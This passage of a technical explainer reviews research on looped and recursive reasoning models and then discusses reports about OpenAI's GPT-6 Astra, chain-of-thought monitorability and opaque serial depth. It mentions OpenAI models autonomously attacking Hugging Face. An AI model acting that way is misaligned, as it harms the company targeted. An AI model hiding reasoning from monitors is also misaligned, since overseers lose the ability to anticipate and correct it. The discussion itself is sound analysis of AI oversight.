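A network can also settle in a state that gives a wrong answer. When Ren and Liu followed HRM through individual hard puzzles, the error usually dropped a little, stayed level for many passes, and then either fell to zero almost at once or never reached it. In some of the failures, the state had settled at a false fixed point, one that gives a wrong grid. In one puzzle they found both a true and a false fixed point. The model solved the puzzle in one or two passes when the state started nearer the true one, but when the state started nearer the false one, it stayed there for a long time or forever.

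Ren and Liu suggest that false fixed points are grids that look nearly right. They counted the repeated digits in each row, column and box, and found that the count rises slightly between the false fixed point and the true one before dropping to zero. A solver that only reduced these repeats would also get stuck at the false fixed point, although they say it is too early to conclude that HRM works this way.

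Settling is therefore poor evidence that an answer is correct. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) compares two Sudoku runs that both almost completely stopped changing within 512 updates. One reached the correct answer. The other reached a grid that obeyed every row, column and box rule but changed one of the given digits, so it was a valid solution to a different puzzle.

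Ren and Liu concluded that HRM guesses more than it reasons, so they tried giving it more guesses. One method runs ten checkpoints (versions of the weights saved during training) and takes a majority vote among the runs that halt. The other runs the model on nine versions of the puzzle with the digits swapped, for example exchanging the 3s and 7s, and translates the answers back before voting. The table gives the share of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles that each combination solved.

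| Method | Hard training puzzles only | With easier copies added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Swapped digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The gain from swapping digits is odd, because the digits in a Sudoku are only labels. HRM's training included transformed versions of its puzzles, yet the model still solved some versions and failed on equivalent ones. Such training encourages a network to treat the labels alike but doesn't guarantee that it will. An architecture that handled all nine digits identically would give equivalent answers to every digit-swapped version, so voting across those versions would add nothing, and a designer could rule out this kind of inconsistency in advance.

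### What the ARC scores depended on

HRM attracted the most attention for its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each task shows a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, a later analysis by ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reports that HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of tasks, which is still impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The hierarchy that HRM is named for seems to contribute little. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system, the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's. Ge and colleagues likewise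 found that a version with only the low-level module did about as well on Sudoku and trained in less than half the time.

The outer loop contributed much more, mostly through training. Allowing two passes instead of one raised the ARC score by 13 points, and eight doubled it. But a model trained with up to 16 passes did well even with only one at test time. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a released copy of TRM also did well with one pass, scoring 38.25%, compared with 40.5% after four. Voting over 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle raised its score more, by 10.75 points.

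On Sudoku, by contrast, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with four other networks and found that those that repeatedly refined their answers kept improving over 16 passes, while the others didn't improve. A plain recurrent transformer solved slightly more whole puzzles than HRM, so here too repeated refinement mattered and the hierarchy didn't clearly help.

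The ARC results also depended on training with examples from the test tasks, which has nothing to do with recursion. HRM trains on each task's examples beforehand and learns a separate list of numbers for each puzzle's identifier. At test time, it receives only the new grid and the identifier. When ARC Prize removed all the training tasks except those in the test, the model still reached 31%, compared with 41% for the full system. It had mostly learned those particular tasks, although it never saw the answers to the test grids.

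TRM has the same design. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave it a blank or random task identifier but left the grids unchanged, its score fell from 40% to exactly zero. They suggest that the identifier works like a key that retrieves a stored program. A designer who knows this can confidently predict that the model will fail on a task it has no identifier for. The drawback is that the model can't take on a new task without more training.

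### Arithmetic outside the training range

HRM and TRM differ in their training methods as well as their architecture, so we can't tell from their scores which of the two matters. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues retrained both on the same data, along with a related model called URM, a network without recursion, and a new recursive model of their own.

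One of their tests hides the operators in a calculation and asks the model to restore them. For example, the answer to (4 ? 5) ? 6 = 26 is × and then +. The longest problems have seven hidden operators and so 4⁷, or 16,384, possible answers. In training, every result lay between 0 and 101, while the OOD problems had results from 102 to 201. Both sets of test problems used combinations of numbers that never appeared in training.

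| Model | Results from 0 to 101 | Results from 102 to 201 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recursion | 78.5% | 7.5% |
| HRM | 92.0% | 13.8% |
| URM | 95.6% | 28.5% |
| TRM | 98.8% | 36.2% |
| New recursive model | 96.3% | 71.2% |

Every recursive model beat the ordinary model outside the training range. But the recursive models' scores there spanned 57 points, compared with 7 points on familiar inputs, so knowing that a model is recursive does little to help predict how well it will do.

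The training method alone could make nearly as much difference. Shakhvalieva and colleagues kept the new model's architecture, data and random seed fixed and changed only which updates they traced the error through. Two settings traced it through the same number of updates, but in different places in the loop. One scored 99.6% on familiar results and 17.9% on the larger ones. The other produced the 71.2% in the table. An engineer who chose between them by the usual held-out test would have picked the one that fails. They ran each setting only once, so the gap may be partly luck. But this is the kind of underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, and building in a loop didn't remove it.

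### Forcing the network to settle

One way to deal with false fixed points is to design an architecture that can't have them. A function is a contraction if it always shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed proportion. If each pass on a given puzzle at least halves that distance, two runs that start 1,024 units apart will be at most 1 unit apart after 10 passes, and at most about 0.001 after 20.

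Such a network can't have two fixed points. If it had two that were 10 units apart, a pass would leave both where they were, but it must also bring them to within 5 units of each other, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for any distance greater than zero. The network must have at least one fixed point because the steps shrink. If the first pass moves the state by 8 units, the next can move it by at most 4, then 2, then 1, so the total movement can never exceed 16 units. The state therefore converges to a fixed point, which is the same for every starting point.

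The function F(z) = z/2 + 3 is a contraction of this kind. Starting from 0 it gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, and starting from 100 it gives 53, 29.5, 17.75 and so on. Both sequences approach 6. A network that applies this function will settle on 6 even if the correct answer to the puzzle is 7, and restarting it from another state can't help, because every starting state leads to 6. The proof of convergence uses only the fact that F halves distances, so it doesn't guarantee that the network settles on the correct answer.

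A contraction does limit how far a change in the input can move the final resting state. If the change shifts the result of a single pass by at most d, it shifts the resting state by at most 2d. In the example, changing the 3 to 3.1 moves the resting state from 6 to 6.2. For a network that reads a sensor, this would guarantee that a slightly wrong reading can't cause a very different result.

Enforcing the condition in a real network is difficult. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) presents a "Contraction Mapping Model" that solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million weights. Its training adds penalties that push it toward stable resting states. Full stability at a resting point requires hundreds of conditions, one for each dimension of the state, and the penalties cover only the first because checking the rest would take too much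 computation. That first condition concerns an average over all directions. If the state shrinks at a rate of 3 in one direction and grows at a rate of 1 in another, it passes, even though runs that differ in the second direction move apart. The model may well settle reliably in practice, but the penalties encourage stability without guaranteeing it.

Other designs come with proofs, usually of something weaker. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose state consists of probabilities for the possible answers. One version provably has at least one fixed point whatever its weights, but it may have several. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a model that halts when its state stops changing, so it can halt at a false fixed point as well as a true one.

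In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026) studied a network that moves its state some fraction of the way back toward the encoded puzzle before each pass. They proved that if this fraction is close enough to 1, the loop has exactly one fixed point and reaches it from almost every starting state. They tested this on 32 Sudokus, with eight starting states each. At the trained fraction of 0.47, the basic loop settled on 91% of the puzzles. When they raised the fraction above 0.8, all eight runs on each puzzle ended in the same state, as the theorem predicts, but that state no longer solved the puzzle.

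A strong pull toward the puzzle erases most of the work of earlier passes, so the runs agree but are probably useless. A network trained with a strong pull might do better, since the researchers changed the strength of the pull after training. But the version that solved 96.6% of Sudoku-Extreme used a much weaker pull, outside the range in which all the runs agreed.

### Agreement and forecasts

A contraction makes one trained network give the same answer from every starting state, but retrained copies can still disagree because each has its own weights and so its own resting state. Ren and Liu's voting experiment suggests that agreement between copies of HRM would be poor. Voting among ten checkpoints from a single training run raised the share of puzzles solved from 55.0% to 64.2%, so the checkpoints must have been solving different puzzles. Copies trained from different seeds have even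 less in common than those checkpoints.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues did make their model's scores much more repeatable. The model had to predict the pattern after a given number of steps in the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a fixed rule. On unfamiliar cases, the standard deviation across three seeds fell from 2.90 points to 0.13 after they limited how far each update could change the state and added several training measures. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.8%. But three seeds is a small number, and models with similar scores can still give different answers, as D'Amour and colleagues' image networks did.

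Forecasting the network's behavior from its internal state looks hard so far. Rodrigues and Kang could read features such as broken Sudoku rules from HRM's state with about 90% accuracy, but deleting those features affected its answers no more than deleting random ones. The features might still help with forecasting, as attention patterns did in Li and colleagues' bracket experiment, but someone would have to test them on unfamiliar puzzles.

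The time a network needs can be unpredictable even when its final answer isn't. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran several recursive models from many slightly different starting states. On hard puzzles, a tiny change in the starting state could increase the number of passes needed by orders of magnitude, because some runs stayed for a long time near almost-correct answers, such as a dead end in a maze. A system with a fixed limit on passes might therefore solve a puzzle from one starting state but reach the limit before solving it from a nearly identical one.

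The most promising predictor of whether an answer is correct is the halting unit, which the released code doesn't use in tests. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) added random noise to TRM's state, ran it up to 100 times per puzzle and kept the answer that this unit rated highest. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 87.28% to 98.75% without retraining. On a mixture of puzzle types, the unit's average rating at the end of a run corresponded to a probability of about 99.8% for correct answers and 0.2% for wrong ones. The rating is available only after the model has run, but before anyone has checked the answer, so it could be used to send doubtful cases to a person. However, the model had trained on all of these kinds of puzzles. Because the unit is a learned part of the same network, it may be no more reliable than the rest of the network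 on a grid with one blank cell.

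## Looped transformers on problems longer than those in training

HRM and TRM mostly worked on puzzles of a fixed size. Other problems can be any length, and a designer who trains a model on problems with up to 11 steps may need to know what it will do on problems with 29 steps. Researchers use the term "length generalization" for success on problems longer than those in training.

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it answers. According to *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), its later layers also can't use a fact that training stored only in the early layers, because each layer has its own weights. For example, to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a transformer typically retrieves the performer, John Lennon, in its early layers and his spouse, Yoko Ono,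 in later ones, so the fact about Lennon's spouse has to be stored in those later layers.

A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so every stored fact is available on every pass. Kohli and colleagues tested this with invented facts, some of which appeared in training only on their own, never in a two-step question. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never learned to combine these facts, however long it trained, but a four-layer block run twice, which has the same total depth, did.

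### Two ways to build the loop

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, compared two existing looped designs. If h is the internal state, e is the encoded input and B is the shared stack of layers, the two updates are:

MR-Loop: next h = B(h + e)

DR-Loop: next h = B(h)

MR-Loop ("matched recurrence") adds the input again on every pass and makes as many passes as the input has tokens. DR-Loop ("decoupled recurrence") receives the input only at the start, and its number of passes doesn't depend on the input's length. That number varies randomly between 2 and 8 in training, and an engineer can choose any number in use. The designs also differ in other ways, such as normalization, so the form of the loop may not explain every difference in their results.

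One of the tasks is a chain of arithmetic. Each step multiplies the current number by the next multiplier, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. With a starting number of 3, multipliers 2, 4 and 5, and modulus 7, the steps are:

- 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, which leaves 0
- 0 × 4 + 1 = 1, which leaves 1
- 1 × 5 + 1 = 6, which leaves 6

The model receives 3, 2, 4 and 5 and must output 6. Training corrects only this final answer, so the model doesn't have to compute the intermediate values 0 and 1.

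The knowledge-graph task has the same form, but with entities in place of numbers and relations in place of multipliers. For example, the task might be to start from a person and find the city where their sister's employer is located. Liang and colleagues used arbitrary symbols, and no relation led from two different entities to the same one. The longest training inputs consisted of a starting entity and 11 relations, for a total of 12 tokens. The table shows how often each design gave the right final answer on 64 problems of each length.

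| Design | 11 steps | 19 steps | 29 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR-Loop | 100% | 70.3% | 1.6% |
| DR-Loop | 96.9% | 40.6% | 3.1% |

The DR-Loop scores are inflated because the researchers picked the best number of passes for each length after seeing the results. Both designs worked well beyond their training length but had almost completely failed by 29 steps.

### What the loop learned

MR-Loop keeps the current entity at one fixed position after the end of the input and applies the next relation to that entity on each pass, so it must track which relation comes next. Liang and colleagues found that the internal state at each relation's position changes once the model has used that relation, and that this change marks the relation as used.

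They tested the marker on problems with 19 relations. On the pass when the model was due to use the 14th relation, they replaced that relation's internal state with the one it would normally have two passes later, after being used. Accuracy at that step fell from 93.8% to 9.4%, because the model usually skipped the relation. They then added the average difference between "due" and "used" states, which they had measured only at relations 5 to 11, and accuracy returned to 93.8%. Adding a random change of the same size instead left accuracy at 9.4%. So the model was reusing a marker it had learned on shorter problems for steps beyond its training range.

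Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, found that copies trained with different seeds can share such a mechanism exactly. Their looped transformers had to track the state of a small machine that moves between states according to a table in the prompt. At step 8 of a 32-step problem, the researchers replaced one internal state with the corresponding state from another problem that had the same remaining inputs. If the model computes each step from the one before, it should then continue as it would on the other problem. All ten copies did so without error for the remaining 24 steps, in all 237 pairs of problems where the correct continuations differed. The researchers could calculate the whole continuation in advance, although none of the problems was longer than those in training.

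### Why longer problems break the loop

In MR-Loop, the marker weakens on later steps. The difference between "due" and "used" states fell from 28.0 at the 11th relation to 9.1 at the 23rd.

The stored entity also deteriorates in long problems, even at steps that the model handles well in shorter ones. Liang and colleagues took problems with 29 relations and ran the model separately on only the first 19 relations of each. Before a given step of the long run, they replaced the state that holds the current entity with the corresponding state from the short run. This raised accuracy on steps 12 to 19 from 5.5% to 83.6%. The correct results of those steps are the same in both runs, so the extra relations must have disrupted the model's work before the steps that use them.

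Once the model makes a mistake, it rarely recovers. In a separate set of 64 problems with 19 relations, 21 runs made an error before the last step. None of them recovered and stayed correct, and only one ended with the right answer. With 29 relations, all 64 runs went wrong, on average at about the eighth pass, well within the range of steps the model was trained on.

Small error rates compound if the model can't recover from errors. If each step independently has a 0.99 chance of success, the chance that 14 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁴, or about 87%, and for 100 steps it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In general, if h is the chance of an error at each step, the chance of completing K steps is (1 − h)ᴷ.

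This formula does not reliably forecast the breaking point, because it assumes a constant error rate, while each of MR-Loop's steps is less reliable in longer problems. MR-Loop solved 70.3% of the 19-step problems, which corresponds to a success rate of about 98.2% per step. At that rate it should solve about 58% of the 29-step problems, but it solved 1.6%. Liang and colleagues give a version of the formula that lets the error rate vary and does not assume independence, but forecasting with it would require knowing the error rates at lengths that nobody has tested.

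### Right answers by shortcuts

A model can also succeed on long problems without doing all the steps. Suppose the modulus in the arithmetic task is 50 and the last two multipliers are 10 and 5. If the number before them is s, the next is 10s + 1, and the last is 5 × (10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6. The remainder is 6 whatever s was, so a model can ignore everything earlier in the problem. With a prime modulus, such as 7, and multipliers that aren't multiples of it, different remainders stay different after each step, so the model can't ignore the earlier steps.

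The results mostly fit this pattern. MR-Loop generalized to longer problems with all five of the non-prime moduli that Liang and colleagues tried, but with only one of the three primes. DR-Loop did so with four of the five non-primes and none of the primes. When the modulus was 50, MR-Loop gave correct answers on longer problems even though the researchers could barely find the early intermediate numbers in its internal state.

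Kohli and colleagues first trained models on problems with up to 40 steps, and the models performed well even at 80. The researchers then replaced internal states one at a time and found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. In that data, the end of a question often nearly determined its answer, so success at 80 steps was poor evidence of how the models would perform on questions without this shortcut. After the researchers rebuilt the data so that no relation could merge two entities, models trained on up to 12 steps reached 19 at best.

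### Extra passes that spoil correct answers

The models that reached 19 steps needed more passes than they had made in training. But too many passes made the answers worse, which researchers call overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the closest competitor. The gap grew at first and then steadily shrank on problems of every length. It peaked at a lower value on longer problems, so extra passes could more easily make those answers wrong.

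The decline can be abrupt. Zhou and colleagues' models solved every 32-step problem after 32 passes, but only 60.8% of them after 33 passes and 22.3% after 64. Training had checked only the last step's answer on the last pass, so it didn't reward preserving an answer any longer. When the researchers instead checked one randomly chosen step of each problem, still on the last pass, accuracy after 64 passes was 99.8%. The model works out early steps on early passes, so it now had to keep those answers until the end. This method requires correct answers for the intermediate steps. Varying the number of passes in training raised accuracy after 64 passes from 30.0% to 85.6% without requiring those answers.

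Overthinking can affect language models too. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) reports how a language model with an internal loop performed on 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test. The model beat a comparable baseline by about 9 percentage points with one iteration per question, but with four it scored 42.93%, below the baseline's 45.96%.

Retrained copies don't always overthink in the same way. Kohli and colleagues trained five copies of a five-pass model from ordinary random starting weights. With extra passes, one copy's performance didn't change, another solved longer problems and remained stable, and the other three improved by varying amounts and then got worse. Results were more consistent when the researchers set some of the starting weights to zero and varied the number of passes in training. All three copies trained this way generalized well to longer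 problems and resisted overthinking. Every copy had the loop, so how similarly they behaved depended on how they were trained.

### Forecasting the breaking point

For one simplified model, researchers can calculate a safe number of passes in advance. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model receives a set of points joined by links and must decide whether a route connects each pair of points. Each additional pass triples the distance that information travels. They trained a model with three passes on chains of four points. On chains of 16 points, it got every pair right with six passes but made mistakes with fewer or more.

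With too few passes, information can't get from one end of a chain to the other. Too many passes cause errors because of a small bias that the model learns in training. After t passes, the model's state is a mixture of real information about the links and a uniform background in which every pair looks equally connected. The share of real information is γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2), where γ is a number slightly below 1 that training determines. The exponent is 13 after three passes and 364, or 28 times as much, after six. If the share were 99% after three passes, it would be about 75% (0.99²⁸) after six, 43% after seven and 8% after eight. Eventually the background dominates and the model outputs connections that don't exist.

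Yang and colleagues proved that every answer is correct when the number of passes is within a certain range, and they gave formulas for its limits. The lower limit depends on properties of the new graph, including the size of its largest connected part and how slowly information spreads through it. The upper limit also depends on the training data and the number of training passes. They also proved that, under further conditions, an engineer can use the training data alone to choose one number of passes that works for every graph up to a certain difficulty.

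This is a proved bound on out-of-distribution inputs, and it is unusually strong because it guarantees correct answers. However, the proof assumes a simplified form of attention and idealized training on the full distribution of examples. The bound is also conservative, since the trained models often succeeded outside the guaranteed range. In theory, training with more passes widens that range, but models trained with six or eight passes from one set of starting weights made almost no progress.

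For more realistic networks, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, propose measuring how the internal state moves from pass to pass. They prove that an answer can't change if the total distance the state has yet to travel is less than its distance from the nearest state that would give a different answer. For instance, if each movement is half the previous one, as in a contraction, and the next is 1 unit, the state has 2 units left to travel. If the nearest state with a different answer is 3 units away, the answer can't change. An engineer can measure the movements so far but has to assume that they will keep shrinking, so for a real network the conclusion that an answer won't change is usually a forecast rather than a proof.

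The researchers classified trained networks as settling, drifting or marginal (in between), based on how their state moved. The settling networks kept or improved their accuracy with extra passes. On Sudokus with more blanks than any in training, the accuracy of the researchers' own design rose from 19% to 34%. On additions with long chains of carried digits, the accuracy of one marginal design fell from 95% after 32 passes to 5% after 128. These tests made problems harder without making them larger. Training on small graphs did not help any of the three kinds of network with larger graphs.

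An engineer would have to take these measurements on the trained network, because the architecture doesn't determine the result. Viakhirev and colleagues' design settled when solving Sudoku but not when doing addition, where a network modeled on TRM did. When they removed the penalty for movement on the last pass from their training objective, their Sudoku solver drifted instead of settling, and its accuracy on the harder puzzles fell from 34% to 3%. A network can also settle on a wrong answer, as HRM's false fixed points showed, and the version of the network that settled most strongly solved nothing.

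Some tasks also require the state to keep changing. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, where a model that settles at a fixed point would stop simulating. One design that limits the size of its updates, without pushing the state toward a fixed point, continued correctly to depth 60 with every seed.

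### Protecting the intermediate results

Zhou and colleagues tested freezing each part of the state as soon as it contained the right answer, as a possible way to prevent overthinking. In models that were already good at keeping their answers, this reduced accuracy from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing each part four passes later did no harm. Apparently an answer becomes readable before the state that holds it is ready for the next step to use.

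Liang and colleagues found a related problem in DR-Loop, where an intermediate state can become too old to use. After five more passes, they could still read the correct entity from the state 96.9% of the time. But when they started another step from that state, the model's average probability for the right result was 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a fresh state. Someone forecasting a model's behavior from its internal state therefore can't assume that a correct intermediate value will lead to a correct next step.

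In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead built a loop that cleans up its state after every pass. The model evaluates a set of linked formulas modulo 23. For example, if a = 20, b = 2 and c = 6, then a + b = 22 and b + c = 8, and their product is 176, which equals 15 modulo 23. Each pass should compute every value whose inputs are already known, and during training they check these values after every pass.

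At the end of each pass, the network converts its state into definite symbols, such as "the value is 22", and starts the next pass from those symbols alone. This works like rounding. If each pass adds an error of 0.1 to a stored 22, the value drifts to 23 after ten passes without rounding, but stays at 22 if it is rounded after every pass.

Rounding can't help if the network picks the wrong symbol, because the next pass then starts from an exact but wrong value, such as 21. The researchers therefore corrupted some of the stored values during training, so that the network learned to detect and correct them. In a simple model, each pass introduces an error with probability 1%, and each later pass repairs an existing error with probability 90%. The chance of being wrong then levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 1.1%. Without repair, it would be about 63% after 100 passes.

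The training problems had up to 32 values. With both rounding and error correction, the looped network solved nearly all problems with up to 128 values. A problem counted as solved only if every value was right. A version with neither did worse as the problems grew. Ordinary transformers trained to write out their intermediate reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought, were nearly perfect up to 32 values, but their accuracy dropped quickly beyond about 40.

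Other designs leave the state continuous and try to stabilize it by normalizing it, limiting each update or guiding it toward a fixed point. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reviews these approaches and presents InfiLoop, a loop designed for far more passes than in any of the experiments above.

Altabaa and colleagues' method needs much more help from its designer, who has to supply the correct intermediate values for training, decide which symbols the state can contain, and increase the number of passes with the depth of the problem. Supplying the intermediate values is easy for arithmetic, where an ordinary program can generate them all, but much harder for a task whose correct steps nobody can list.

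## Recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra and the readability of its reasoning

Altabaa and colleagues made their loop reliable by converting its state into definite symbols after every pass. Commercial reasoning models do something similar with ordinary language. The model writes an intermediate step, takes that text back in as input, and continues. People can read the same text, or have another model read it, and so learn what the reasoning model is about to do.

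Reading a model's chain of thought is one of the few practical ways to anticipate how a large model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization, and that reading chains of thought became extremely important to OpenAI for studying how its models generalize beyond their training. Such forecasts come late, because the model is already running when it produces the text, and the text is not a complete record of the computation. It can still help predict behavior, as Li and colleagues' attention patterns did without fully causing it.

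A loop can make a model's reasoning harder to read. When asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model that can't combine the two facts internally can write down "John Lennon" and continue from there, so a reader sees the intermediate step. Kohli and colleagues' looped model learned to combine such facts internally, so it could answer without writing that step down. The ability that lets a looped model carry a rule further may also remove evidence that people use to predict what it will do.

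### The report about Astra and OpenAI's reply

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for a looped transformer. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this claim came from a single anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning done in a model's internal numbers rather than in words.) The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

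Pachocki replied within hours. In a post reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), he called the reporting confused and wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons didn't depend on architecture. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to the same post.

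Other statements from the company are hard to reconcile. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping, which would confirm that Astra uses it. But *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that it would be a dark day when a leading lab trained a recurrent language model at this scale, and that "this day is not today". Perhaps he meant only models with much more recurrence. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not describe the architecture. On September 9, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026).

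OpenAI has publicly committed to a figure for depth, but that figure fits a looped model and an ordinary one equally well. The evidence that Astra uses a loop comes mainly from The Information's source and Kahn's account. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* puts the number of passes at three or four, but this is a guess.

### The objections

Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. A year earlier, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations had published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper about preserving readable reasoning. Pachocki was a co-author. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears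 to think without showing its work* that the paper asked developers to report how well people can monitor their models.

Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". In July 2026, several OpenAI models had autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wildeford told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. He said that if OpenAI was moving away from readable reasoning, it was going in the wrong direction.

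Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of the 2025 paper, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thanked Pachocki for keeping Astra's depth low but worried that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

Pachocki's figure is a better answer to Adler and Wildeford than to Kokotajlo. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also asked whether the number of passes was a "dial" that OpenAI could easily turn up later, and the figure doesn't settle that. After training, an engineer can run a looped model for ten times as many passes but can't turn an ordinary 64-layer model into a 640-layer one.

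It is less clear whether anyone would want to use more passes. The small looped models in the previous section often spoiled correct answers when they ran for too long. Published language models also haven't moved toward more passes as they have grown. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights, trained with an average of 32 passes, while the much larger Loopie uses two. Raschka reports that the developers of another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, found that using more than two passes barely helped and made training much more expensive. None of these models is near Astra's scale, so this is only weak evidence about what OpenAI could do.

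### Opaque serial depth

The formal counterpart of Pachocki's "depth" is opaque serial depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, March 2026) defines it as the length of the longest chain of computation between readable points, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. To count the steps, the researchers break the computation into simple operations on one or two numbers. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, and only those that depend on an earlier result add depth.

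They work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

- The first layer multiplies and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- The second layer multiplies, adds four products and applies the ReLU. Adding four numbers in pairs takes 2 steps, so the layer takes 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four products, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. In practice these figures are upper limits, because another arrangement might compute the same function in fewer steps, and finding the one with the fewest is generally intractable.

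Running a layer again adds as much depth to a transformer as adding another layer. If each layer takes 150 steps, a model that runs 32 layers twice has a depth of 32 × 2 × 150 = 9,600, the same as a model that runs 64 layers once. Both produce a readable token after every 9,600 steps, so the looped model stores half as many layers but has no more steps for hidden reasoning than the 64-layer model. If only some layers repeat, the fixed ones count once, so a model with 8 fixed layers and a block of 14 that runs four times also has the depth of 64 layers.

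In the September coverage, Kahn incorrectly wrote that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Raschka objects that looping doesn't suppress the chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and a larger model would also add hidden computation.

The accounts of Astra describe repeated passes on one token, not a hidden state passed from each token to the next without going through the text. That would be a much bigger change, because every new token can then lengthen the hidden chain of steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on this chain that range from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's limit.

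Limited depth is a structural reason to expect a model's reasoning to be readable. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, shallow computations can't solve some problems, including a formal version of planning, even with a great deal of parallel work. A shallow model has to write down intermediate steps to solve them. This is the closest thing here to a proved bound, but it only limits how much a model can work out between tokens and doesn't tell us what the model will do. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that the limit is tight enough to help, and considers a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that he asked experts in circuit complexity, who have so far agreed that a depth limit achieves little unless it is very low.

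The figure also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text and revises it over as many as 48 rounds, passing tokens and lists of numbers from each round to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if nobody can read those intermediate states, but only 1.1 times if people can. When they restricted the lists to a few likely tokens per position, mostly guesses at the final text, the model performed just as well. In tests, another model could learn roughly as much from DiffusionGemma's reasoning as from the ordinary model's. Anyone relying on the larger figure would have wrongly predicted a serious loss of readability.

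Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tried to remove some of this judgment. They count an output as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and nobody has since added new symbols or repurposed the old ones. An engineer can apply this rule before training starts. In openly available models, the resulting depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. But the rule ignores most later training, even training that makes the text illegible. Depth is therefore a proxy for how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and people still have to test whether they can understand what it does write.

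### Why Astra's reasoning became less informative

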